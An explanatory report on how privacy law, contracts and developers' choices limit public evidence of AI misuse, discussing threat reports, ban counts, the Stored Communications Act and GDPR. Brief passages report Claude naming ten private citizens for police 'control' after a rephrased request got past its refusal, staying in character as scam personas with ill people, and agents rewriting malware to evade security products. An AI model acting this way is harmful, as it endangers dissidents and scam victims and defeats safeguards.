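# How Confidentiality Obligations Shape the Public Evidence on AI Misuse

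## How misuse becomes known, and what can keep it from the public

AI misuse is a person's use of an AI model to cause harm or break the law. Examples include a swindler having a chatbot write fake invoices and a spy having one sort through stolen mail. Damage that a model does without anyone asking for it is a different problem, with its own evidence and remedies.

The companies that train large AI models (developers) usually also run them for customers. What customers type into OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, for example, goes to that company's servers, so the company is often the only party able to notice what customers are doing. Everyone else depends on developers' published reports, court files, arrests, news stories, and public catalogues of AI incidents, which volunteers and institutes compile mostly from news. That record has large gaps. Some exist because of confidentiality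 obligations, which are legal or contractual duties to keep information from others. Others exist because a company chose not to disclose the misuse or never noticed it, and someone who has only the public record can't easily tell which.

A banned account is not proof of misuse. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, but its grounds for a ban include breaches of its terms of service and use from countries where it does not offer Claude, and the published total does not separate bans by reason.

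### How a developer finds misuse

AI companies first screen for misuse with software. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude that each check for particular violations while a conversation is going on. They have to handle trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) without using too much computing power or penalising innocent customers, so someone has to decide how suspicious a message must look before the system flags it. Uploaded images go through hash-matching, which compares their digital fingerprints with those of known child abuse images, though Anthropic mentions this only for its own products, not for those that other firms build on Claude. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists much the same tools, along with reports from users and notices from outsiders.

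Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. A single flattering product review looks harmless, but thousands from one account point to a business. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, which reveals patterns such as click farms (operations that fake online popularity). Its researchers wanted this because classifiers are built to detect harms that someone anticipated. Having people read the interactions that classifiers don't flag would raise privacy concerns, and there are far too many to read.

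People review activity after it has been flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. In OpenAI's work against child sexual exploitation, human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged possible abuse.

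Investigators can also start with leads from outside the company. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, some leads come from intelligence partners and open sources. The company's investigators also watch hacker forums and messaging platforms where attackers might talk. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which it found through both automated safeguards and investigators' work. Attackers can still conceal their misuse by using a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's API key, the password its software uses to call an AI model, and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

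How much misuse a developer knows about depends on how hard it looks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, treats developers' figures as biased because companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and their criteria may change from one year to the next. If known cases double, the cause might be twice as much misuse or a larger team finding more of it.

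### One banned account, six filters

Misuse that has been detected may still not reach the public record. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. The funnel covers AI harms of every kind, and an invented case shows how it works for misuse.

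Suppose a man opens a chatbot account in March and uses it for invoice fraud. He pastes in real emails from a building supplier, has the model copy their style, and sends forty small contractors a letter announcing new bank details. Three pay him. In May the developer bans the account.

*Detection* requires that the harm occurs and that someone could detect it. Each of the fraudster's letters looks like ordinary business correspondence on its own, so a classifier may well miss it. Forty letters in one supplier's name reveal the fraud, but they take two months to accumulate. Mengesha and colleagues use *attribution* for the next step, in which somebody recognises the harm as an AI failure. (Security investigators use the same word for identifying the culprit.) In the fraudster's case, the contractors know that they have lost money but not that a chatbot wrote the letter, while the developer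 has the letters but does not know that anyone paid.

*Recording* means that a record of the harm is created and survives. The developer keeps its copy of the conversations only as long as its retention rules allow. Some business accounts have zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. If the man had obtained such an account, there might be no conversations to review. The contractors' complaints to their banks will probably last longer, but they don't mention AI.

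The fourth filter, *disclosure and reporting*, is the one most likely to keep the fraudster's case from the public. The record has to reach someone who reports it, and the ban notice goes only to the fraudster. OpenAI says that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, happens directly between the company and the user. Developers do publish threat reports on misuse they found and stopped, but Anthropic picked the cases in its September 2026 report as "the most notable and novel" and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". Defrauding three contractors is fairly typical, so a report that selects cases this way would probably leave it out.

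Even if a threat report mentions him, a database still has to pick the report up (*capture*). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares recorded incidents with companies' filings to investors, notes that the databases rely on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The case must also fall within the database's *scope*. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms that involve an AI system. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls a danger that has not yet led to harm a "hazard" and reserves "incident" for actual harm. If the developer had stopped the man before he sent any letters, the case might have counted as an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD monitor. Neither could easily list a statement such as "we banned several hundred accounts for invoice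 fraud", because it describes no single event.

Mengesha and colleagues point out that the biases at these filters multiply. If each case had an independent 80 percent chance of passing each of the six filters, only about one in four would pass them all. They also acknowledge that their methods are poorly suited to deliberate harm, because attackers disclose nothing and failed attacks go unreported. They could not classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams because the data were inadequate.

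Misuse can also become known when people investigate a severe harm and find that the person responsible had used an AI system. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user who had been talking to ChatGPT about gun violence, but did not tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and police, journalists and the victims' lawyers later uncovered the conversations. If she had hurt nobody, the public would presumably not have learned of the ban.

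### Cannot see, may not disclose, chooses not to

The filters locate the point at which a case is lost. For judging a developer's silence the reason matters more. The developer may be unable to see the misuse; it may see it and be under a duty not to disclose it; or it may be free to disclose it and decide against doing so. The invoice fraudster belongs under the last heading, since the developer could have described his scheme without naming anyone and did not think it worth a paragraph. (Capture and scope fall outside this division. A case lost there is already public, and merely missing from the catalogue.)

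Four kinds of duty can forbid disclosure:

- Privacy law limits what a company may do with personal information and, for some stored communications, to whom it may hand the contents. Whether the main American statute on stored communications covers chatbots at all is unsettled.
- Classification is a government's decision that only people with clearance may see certain information, and breaking it can be a crime. It can reach a developer when misuse touches an intelligence operation, or when the customer is a military or intelligence agency.
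- Customer contracts can oblige a developer to keep a business's data confidential, or not to keep it at all. The parties wrote these duties themselves and can rewrite them, which nobody can do with a statute.
- Investigations bring requests, and sometimes court orders, for silence, so that a suspect does not learn what the police have. A duty of this kind normally ends with the case, though a case can take years.

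A company may also want to keep misuse quiet when no duty requires it to. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Publishing a threat report carries legal risk too, because a victim's lawyer can read it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that an account of a company's monitoring may embarrass the company and may help people get around the monitoring. That paper is about models that companies use in-house, but a detailed account of a misuse case reveals the same sort of information.

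These reasons are open to dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) examines privacy, security and trade secrets as objections to transparency and finds the first two weaker than they sound. It argues that privacy is no obstacle to the great majority of the disclosures it wants, and that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security. It makes privacy exceptions for companies' internal training data and detailed usage data, and a misuse case consists of detailed usage data. Still, a developer can de-identify a case by removing the details that point to a person, as Anthropic did when it described the theft of the API key without naming the key's owner.

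The three causes also overlap. A developer that sells zero data retention cannot see certain misuse afterwards, but only because it agreed not to keep the record. A company may also cite a duty that turns out not to bind it. The survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, which asked the court to keep the killer's conversations sealed from the public, citing the province's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the American Stored Communications Act. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the judge found none of these grounds sufficient. Neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy (the province opposed it), and OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

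A developer's statement that it may not disclose something is therefore a legal claim that a court might reject. OpenAI may still have believed its arguments, even though it failed to carry its burden. The judge did withhold one part of the logs for now, the tactical advice on explosives and other weapons. The plaintiffs themselves had asked for that, so even people who want the rest published share the concern about teaching attackers.

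### Four audiences

"Disclosure" can mean telling the public, other developers, a regulator or the police, and a duty that bars one of these may still allow the others.

The police can learn of misuse that may not be disclosed to the public. American law permits, but does not require, a provider to disclose communications in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 public documents from six American companies to find out when they make referrals, which are voluntary reports of users to the authorities. None of the companies disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral or whether the user is told afterwards. OpenAI came closest to specifying the facts, with a standard of "imminent and credible" risk to others. A referral can make a case public indirectly.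 In September 2026, a Florida woman was arrested after she told Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun and Anthropic contacted the authorities. The law does require providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it. Anthropic filed 15,079 child-safety reports there in the first half of 2026, but the public sees only the total and a rough breakdown by how the company found the material.

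A developer that bans a user has reason to warn other developers, since the user can open an account with one of them. Six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) share information under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, so a small invoice fraud would probably not qualify. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) names antitrust concerns, liability and contracts as barriers to sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes an antitrust exemption like the one American law already gives to companies that exchange warnings about cyberattacks. None of these limits on sharing prevents a developer from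 publishing the same warning.

Regulators usually learn of misuse because a law requires certain events to be reported, and so far few events are covered. California's law on frontier developers and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires that the public be told of a report. Information given to a government in confidence can still become public, however. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports interviews with companies that sell AI to American public agencies, one of which complained that "everything's FOIAed", meaning that anyone can request the documents under freedom-of-information law. A supplier that expects this will write for an agency only what it is willing to have published.

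## Developers' own case reports and account counts

Developers disclose misuse mainly through their threat reports, which OpenAI began publishing in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of users, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That is about two a month, but the figure covers only networks that OpenAI chose to report, so it doesn't show how many the company shut down without reporting them.

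Anthropic publishes less often but at greater length. It released three reports in 2025 and another in September 2026, which covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic divides these operations into seven harm areas: cyber operations, influence operations (covert attempts to sway opinion), surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission).

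### How the companies choose their cases

The mix of cases in Anthropic's report is very unlikely to match the mix of misuse on its platform. Ten cases concern surveillance, nine influence operations, six hacking and six weapons, while only one concerns fraud. If those proportions were typical, people would use Claude for weapons work six times as often as for fraud. Anthropic says that it picked notable and novel cases. It seems to have included the one fraud case because of its size, since it acknowledges that the techniques were not new. In that case, a Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which three out of four profiles were personas run by Claude, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

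Anthropic is the injured party in the distillation cases. It accuses seven Chinese AI companies by name and gives large, exact figures for what it says they took, such as the 151 million exchanges it attributes to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic notes that Google published a tracker of distillation attacks earlier in the year, and OpenAI has complained of them since early 2025. Developers have a commercial reason to document distillation that they don't have for invoice fraud.

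OpenAI also explains why it finds certain cases interesting. In August 2026 it described a Russian campaign built around a website of copied academic work. The company admitted that the campaign had reached few people, but thought that its elaborate construction set it apart. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American data centres, with the stated aim of helping the public recognise foreign attempts to manipulate their debates. These are sensible reasons to write about a case, but a selection rule would also have to tell readers which cases the company considered and how many it passed over.

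Anthropic places none of the operators in its September report in the United States. Readers cannot tell whether this is because foreign governments and criminals account for the most notable misuse, because investigators look hardest at accounts from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, or because the company finds domestic cases more awkward to publish.

### What three case reports contain and leave out

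Three cases show what readers typically learn from developers' reports. In the first, a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude throughout its work, from phishing emails to sorting stolen data. Whenever a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product no longer did.

The second comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). In an operation OpenAI named "Date Bait", scammers advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. A flirtatious chatbot passed the men on to human operators, who used ChatGPT to press them into ever larger payments for invented "missions".

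The third began in May 2026, when one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

| | Russian espionage (Anthropic) | "Date Bait" (OpenAI) | Chikungunya research (Anthropic) |
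|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Probable Russian state group; one operator's alias | Scam workers, very likely in Cambodia | Access platform; countries and institutions withheld |
| Method | Described in detail | Described in detail | Evasion described in detail, research only in outline |
| Targets | More than 20 organisations, by type and region | Indonesian men with an interest in luxury | No attack alleged |
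| Indicators of compromise | Published | Names of the fake services | None |
| Accounts banned | No number | "A cluster" and one business customer | No number |
| Victims | Mostly unnamed | Identities blacked out, losses unverified | None alleged |
| Result of telling the authorities | Not given | No referral mentioned | Not given |

(Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems.)

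No duty requires developers to leave out totals such as the number of accounts in a case or the number of cases investigators closed in a year. These numbers identify nobody, reveal no customer's secrets, and would not help attackers much. Leaving them out is therefore a choice, though perhaps an innocent one, since nobody may have compiled them.

The reasons for missing information about victims are more mixed. The Date Bait scammers had ChatGPT write status reports that listed each victim and the sum they still hoped to extract, which they called the "kill" value. OpenAI printed part of one report with the identities blacked out. Privacy would justify that redaction whether or not the law required it. OpenAI could not establish how much the victims lost, because its main evidence was what the scammers typed. It begins its account of the case by saying that the network was likely defrauding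 hundreds of victims a month. In the paragraph on impact, it more cautiously refers to hundreds of *targets* at a time and to claims it could not verify.

Anthropic does not say which ministries and drone makers the Russian group stole from, or why it withholds their names. Security is a better explanation than privacy law, which primarily protects people, because naming an organisation whose passwords were stolen tells other attackers where to try. The victims or investigators may also have asked Anthropic to withhold the names. Anthropic does not keep the identity of organisations secret in general, since the same report names a French advertising agency and a Turkish technology company as the operators behind two influence campaigns. Victims who are not publicly named may still be informed. In a case involving the ShinyHunters extortion group, Anthropic says that it worked with victims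 to repair the damage.

In describing referrals, Anthropic usually says that it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves open whether it did so in a given case. The company may not know what the authorities then did, and if it does, a continuing investigation could be a reason not to disclose it. Some technical details go only to the people who can act on them. For example, Anthropic published web addresses and app names from the dating network but gave the identities behind the app-store listings directly to Apple and Google.

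In the biological cases, Anthropic says it is withholding the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It explains that the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them could put them at risk. It cites no law as a reason for withholding these details. The risk to the scientists explains withholding the institutions and countries better than the agents and techniques, which Anthropic more likely withheld to avoid teaching readers something dangerous. It did not withhold every agent, since it names chikungunya and describes another project as work on H5 bird flu.

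The biological chapter also comes close to giving a denominator. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It published this total without exposing anyone, but did not say how many of the 35 it found worrying or how many accounts it searched.

### What outsiders can confirm

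Developers often learn about an operation from what its members write to their bosses. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under invented journalists' names. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce the propaganda. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of what the Russians' front organisation published.

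OpenAI looked into the successes that the operators claimed, because people who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate. It could check these claims because propaganda has to appear in public to work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that stories planted in established media appeared to have spread further than posts from fake accounts. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. Anthropic's ratings on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far a campaign spreads, go no higher than four.

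Espionage leaves traces on victims' machines, where a security company may find them, as happened with GTG-20006. Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* (2026), published at the end of July, about two months before Anthropic's report, describes attacks through the Wi-Fi of hotels and conference centres. The attackers redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, which offered fake browser or system updates containing malware. Microsoft analysed the malware and published four web domains, six network addresses and two file fingerprints, with the date it first saw each. Any company can search its own records for these, but nobody outside Anthropic can search the Russians' conversations with Claude.

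The two accounts fit together well. In July, Microsoft was still working out how the attackers had got into so many hotel networks, but it suspected a shared supplier because the networks used similar equipment and management systems. In September, Anthropic reported that the group had used stolen administrator passwords to break into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. The malware provides a smaller match. Microsoft found a program disguised as "Cloud Sync Service", and Anthropic's list of the group's tools includes CloudSyncSvc, which is presumably the same program.

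Microsoft's evidence is weaker on who was responsible. Microsoft and Anthropic both connect the attackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. But Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation, and Anthropic says only that its attribution agrees with public reporting, so the two attributions may rest partly on each other. According to CPO Magazine, the security firm ReliaQuest described a similar campaign and linked it to a different Russian service, the military intelligence agency GRU.

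The evidence that Claude was used in the operation comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Microsoft says that the attackers used AI for a significant portion of their work, but the technical sign it describes is that the comments in one program look as though an AI model might have written them. Microsoft does not name the model or confirm Anthropic's reports that the attackers stole drone designs and took more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

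OpenAI's cases also overlap with outside evidence. One group of Chinese-speaking users matched hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking, and at least one email address had reportedly been used both to open a ChatGPT account and to send phishing messages. Korean-speaking users resembled a group that another firm, Trellix, had described. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in Trellix's report, so ChatGPT may contribute little even to a confirmed attack by a confirmed user. The FBI had already publicly warned about another of OpenAI's cases, a scam in which fake law firms offered to recover stolen money.

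Outside confirmation of this kind is much harder to get when the whole offence takes place in a conversation with an AI model. Anthropic describes a Chinese security bureau that had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad. No security company has software on the bureau's computers, and the dissidents may never learn of the briefings. Anthropic's report is the only source for the case, which might otherwise have left no public trace.

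### What the counts of banned accounts measure

Individual cases, however well confirmed, cannot show whether misuse is growing. The most detailed attempt to count it is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 of the accounts the company banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026. The investigators included only accounts they knew enough about to classify what the user had done. They anonymised the data, so privacy did not prevent them from publishing it.

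They extracted every technique listed in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, from a summary of each account's activity. This gave 13,873 observations. Developing malware was the most common purpose, with 560 accounts (67.3 percent) using Claude for it. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and these accounts had the clearest tendency towards high risk scores.

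The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and has three components: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and what harm resulted or could have. Guru and colleagues add the components, so a user who built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. A conventional risk formula would multiply them, and a zero in any component would make the total zero. Adding suits people who must decide which accounts deserve attention, but because the score measures how worrying an account is, a higher average does not necessarily mean more damage.

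The share of the accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of the year to 56.1 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations and that their activities carry higher risk. The first claim does not follow from the figures they give for it, because those figures are shares, which can rise even if the number of attackers falls.

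Even the second part is uncertain, because a change in detection could produce the same figures without any change in the attackers. Suppose that 1,000 higher-risk and 1,000 lower-risk attackers are active in each half of the year, and that Anthropic always catches 20 percent of the lower-risk ones. In the first half, it catches 10 percent of the higher-risk attackers, so it bans 100 of them and 200 others, and the higher-risk share of bans is 33 percent. In the second half, better tools let it catch 25 percent of them, so it bans 250 of them and 200 others, and the share rises to 56 percent.

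The ratio of higher-risk to lower-risk accounts among those banned equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two groups' detection rates. In the study, the ratio among banned accounts rose from about 0.50 to about 1.28, a factor of roughly 2.5. That increase could come entirely from a change in the attackers, entirely from a change in detection, or from both.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They argue that users' requests changed too, because looking up accounts on a victim's system became 8.9 percent more common and automated data theft 6.2 percent, while developing tools became 12 percent less common. But those figures cover only users Anthropic caught, so a new detector for data theft would shift them in the same direction. Stronger evidence of a real change is that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. That number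 should have gone up if investigators had merely begun to record more about each user. Some of the rise is probably real, since models became much better at running attacks during the year, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much.

Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how many accounts each detection method found in each half, and by repeating the calculation for a method that stayed the same. Otherwise the problem will get worse, because Anthropic has used the study's results to tune its classifiers towards the highest-risk users. Those users' share of future bans should rise even if their share of attackers does not.

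The OECD's incident monitor lists the study as a single entry, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary omits the caveat and presents the result as "a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks".

Developers' transparency pages give running totals that cover far more accounts than the case reports, but in far less detail. Anthropic reports 11.4 million bans without breaking them down by reason, and two of the biological cases suggest that even a breakdown could obscure what banned users were doing. The researchers in those cases were working on toxins. Anthropic's biological classifier, which it designed to stop novices from making known weapons, had let most of their work through, so Anthropic banned them for using Claude from countries where it is not available. A table of bans by reason would presumably count them as location violations.

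Anthropic's total of child-safety reports is easier to interpret because those reports are compulsory, so the total does not depend on what anyone at Anthropic finds notable. It still depends on how thoroughly the company looks. Developers' counts of government requests for user data are less useful as evidence of AI misuse, since police may request a suspect's chat history even when AI played no part in the crime.

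OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them, but it did not publish the two counts behind the ratio. A scammer who wants a message translated has reason to disguise the request, unlike someone asking whether a text message is a scam. OpenAI will therefore miss more of the scammers, which inflates the ratio.

### The charge of marketing

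Many security professionals distrust these reports. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes how some study them while others dismiss them as marketing. Some critics also expect an AI company's reports to match those of the best security firms. Forrester, which advises businesses on technology, agrees that the reports are marketing. Distrust of AI keeps companies from buying it, and a report that shows the developer catching attackers and fixing the weakness helps to overcome that distrust.

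Forrester still thinks the cynics are mistaken, because only the companies that run the models can see this activity. It adds that security vendors are in a weak position to complain, since they seldom discuss attacks on themselves and often require customers to sign a nondisclosure agreement before sharing details.

Some passages in Anthropic's September report could help the company sell its products. Early on, the report says that, apart from one distillation case, nobody in it had misused the company's newest and strongest models. The biological chapter ends by recommending trusted-access programmes and data retention, both of which Anthropic wants anyway. But Anthropic also admits a good deal that could hurt sales. Claude refused to write a Chinese police report on dissidents, then named ten private citizens for "control" after the request was rephrased. On the dating apps, it stayed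 in character with people who told it they were seriously ill. A consultant used it to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and the ban came too late to stop the system from running. The platform behind the chikungunya request was back within days of its ban.

The reports have also helped competitors. OpenAI learned from one of Anthropic's reports that an actor it had banned was behind an influence operation on Claude, and thanked Anthropic for the detail that made the connection possible. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI.

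None of this settles how much marketing affects which cases developers publish. A company that wants to look vigilant can report operations it caught early and leave out those that ran for a year, and every statement in the report would still be true.

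## Conversation records and privacy law

A developer that wanted to tell the public more about misuse would start with its users' conversations, because they show what users were trying to do. Privacy law protects these conversations more closely than almost anything else a developer holds. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 protects messages regardless of whom they are about, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal information in any form.

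### The American ban and its exceptions

The ban in section 2702 of the Act, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, applies to electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. It covers these companies only if they serve the public, so it does not restrict a firm that runs a model for its own staff.

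Neither kind of company may knowingly divulge the contents of its users' communications to "any person or entity", which includes the public as well as the police. Contents include what the user and the model wrote and, under the legal definition, any information about the substance, purport or meaning of a message.

The Act then lists exceptions, four of which matter for misuse:

- **Consent.** A provider may disclose a message if the sender or the recipient agrees. A fraudster is unlikely to agree when asked, but he may have done so when he accepted the terms of service. OpenAI is making an argument of this kind against a user who says that it passed her queries to Meta and Google. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), the company contends that she accepted terms under which it might disclose prompts to third parties.
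- **Protecting the provider.** A company may disclose what it has to in order to run its service or protect its own rights or property. This suits a complaint that a rival copied its model much better than it suits a fraud on somebody else. Even then, the disclosure must be "necessarily incident" to the protection, and printing a transcript for the public rarely would be.
- **Child abuse.** Contents may go to the national clearing house along with the reports that providers have to file there.
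- **Emergencies.** Contents may go to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury leaves no time to wait.

Another exception lets a provider give contents to the police if it obtained them inadvertently and they seem to concern a crime. A developer that runs classifiers to find crimes would have trouble arguing that it obtained the contents inadvertently.

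The Stored Communications Act has no exception for research, journalism or the public interest. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, argue that courts cannot add one. They reason that Congress listed even obvious exceptions, such as delivering a message to its addressee, so it must have meant the list to be complete. Stephanie Pell is a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Salgado ran Google's dealings with law enforcement for 13 years.

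Records, meaning facts about the account such as dates and payment, get much weaker protection. A provider may give them to anyone except a government body. As far as this Act goes, a developer could tell a newspaper that a named customer opened an account in March, paid by card and lost the account in May, but it would need one of the exceptions to tell the police the same thing. (Its own privacy policy, or a state law, might still stop it from telling the newspaper.)

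### Whether the ban reaches chatbots

These rules bind a developer only if its chatbot is one of the two kinds of service the Act covers. An email provider carries messages between people, but a request to ChatGPT for a fake invoice goes only to OpenAI's computers.

Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that a communication does not require a second person. Congress knew in 1986 that people would send data to a computer to have it stored or processed for their own purposes, as they now do with prompts, and it defined communications broadly enough to include this.

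In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, based on a March 2026 lecture, Pfefferkorn also argues from how courts treat websites. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a company's own server as electronic communications, and they have accepted that search terms can be contents. She concludes that prompts and answers are contents too, and that AI companies are at least one of the two kinds of provider. She also points to a federal warrant for ChatGPT data in which the agent who applied for it cited the Act, but she concedes that he may have just reused his template for email warrants.

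The website argument shows that prompts are communications, but Pfefferkorn also needs to show that the developer *provides* a communication or computing service, because the ban applies only to companies that do. Receiving messages from customers is not enough. In 2005 a federal court held that the airline JetBlue had not become such a provider by taking bookings online. Another problem with the argument is that if the developer is the intended recipient of a prompt, the consent exception would seem to let it consent to its own disclosure. The case for treating a chatbot as a remote computing service looks stronger, since a chatbot processes what the customer sends.

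The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosure by remote computing services covers contents that a company holds solely to provide storage or processing, if it has no authority to access them for other services. Developers commonly use consumers' conversations to train models and search them for misuse, so the ban may not cover those conversations. In the California Court of Appeal's *Snap, Inc. v. The Superior Court of San Diego County* (2024), a man accused of murdering his brother sought his brother's messages from Snapchat, Facebook and Instagram. The court held that the Act did not bar the companies from disclosing the messages, because their business models let them access and use their customers' information.

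Pell and Salgado think this ruling would leave the Act with little force. If an email company scanned attachments for malware or child abuse images, the Act would no longer protect anything it scanned. They regard such scanning as one more form of processing and point out that nearly everything a company does has a commercial purpose. If the ruling were applied to chatbots, the monitoring that lets a developer discover misuse would also free the developer to publish what it found. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case in September 2024. As of July 2026, the law firm GMSR's page on the appeal, *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, listed no decision.

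Most lawyers who have written about the question expect courts to apply the Act to chatbots. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a 2026 panel whose members all thought so, though they said the Act's outdated definitions might lead a court to disagree. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) also describes coverage as likely, but found no reported decision squarely on the point. The Canadian Press reports that the judge in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits has since found that OpenAI failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This leaves open whether the Act applies, because another company might argue the point better.

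OpenAI's own conduct is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the Act. In the "Date Bait" case, it published part of a status report that ChatGPT had written for the scammers. If the Act covers ChatGPT, this was a public disclosure of message contents. Blacking out the victims' names would not make it lawful, since the Act has no exception for anonymised messages. OpenAI would have to justify the publication by the scammers' acceptance of its terms or by some other exception.

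### What EU law protects

The GDPR applies to any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to a living person who is or could be identified. In a fraud case, this includes information about the fraudster, the employee whose emails he imitated, and any victim who trades under their own name. The GDPR does not protect companies themselves, so it does not stop a developer from naming a firm that ran an influence campaign.

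Anyone who uses personal data, which includes publishing it, needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is one, but a developer writing about misuse would more likely claim "legitimate interests". The developer must then show that it or the public has a real interest in the publication, that the publication is necessary for that interest, and that the interests of the person concerned do not override it. Necessity is the hardest to show, because names are not necessary if an account without them would warn people just as well.

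Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The developer needs explicit consent or another narrow ground to process it, and a legitimate interest is not enough. Misuse cases contain a lot of this data. Records of a police bureau's work on dissidents include the dissidents' political opinions, and records of a romance scam include details of its victims' private lives.

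Under Article 10 of the GDPR, a private company may process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. It is not entirely clear whether this covers a developer's private conclusion that a user committed fraud. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rule covers information about criminal proceedings even if they do not establish an offence, but a banned user may never face proceedings. British law, which retained the GDPR after Britain left the EU, expressly includes alleged offences. A cautious developer would assume that Article 10 applies and would then have to look for an authorisation in each country's law.

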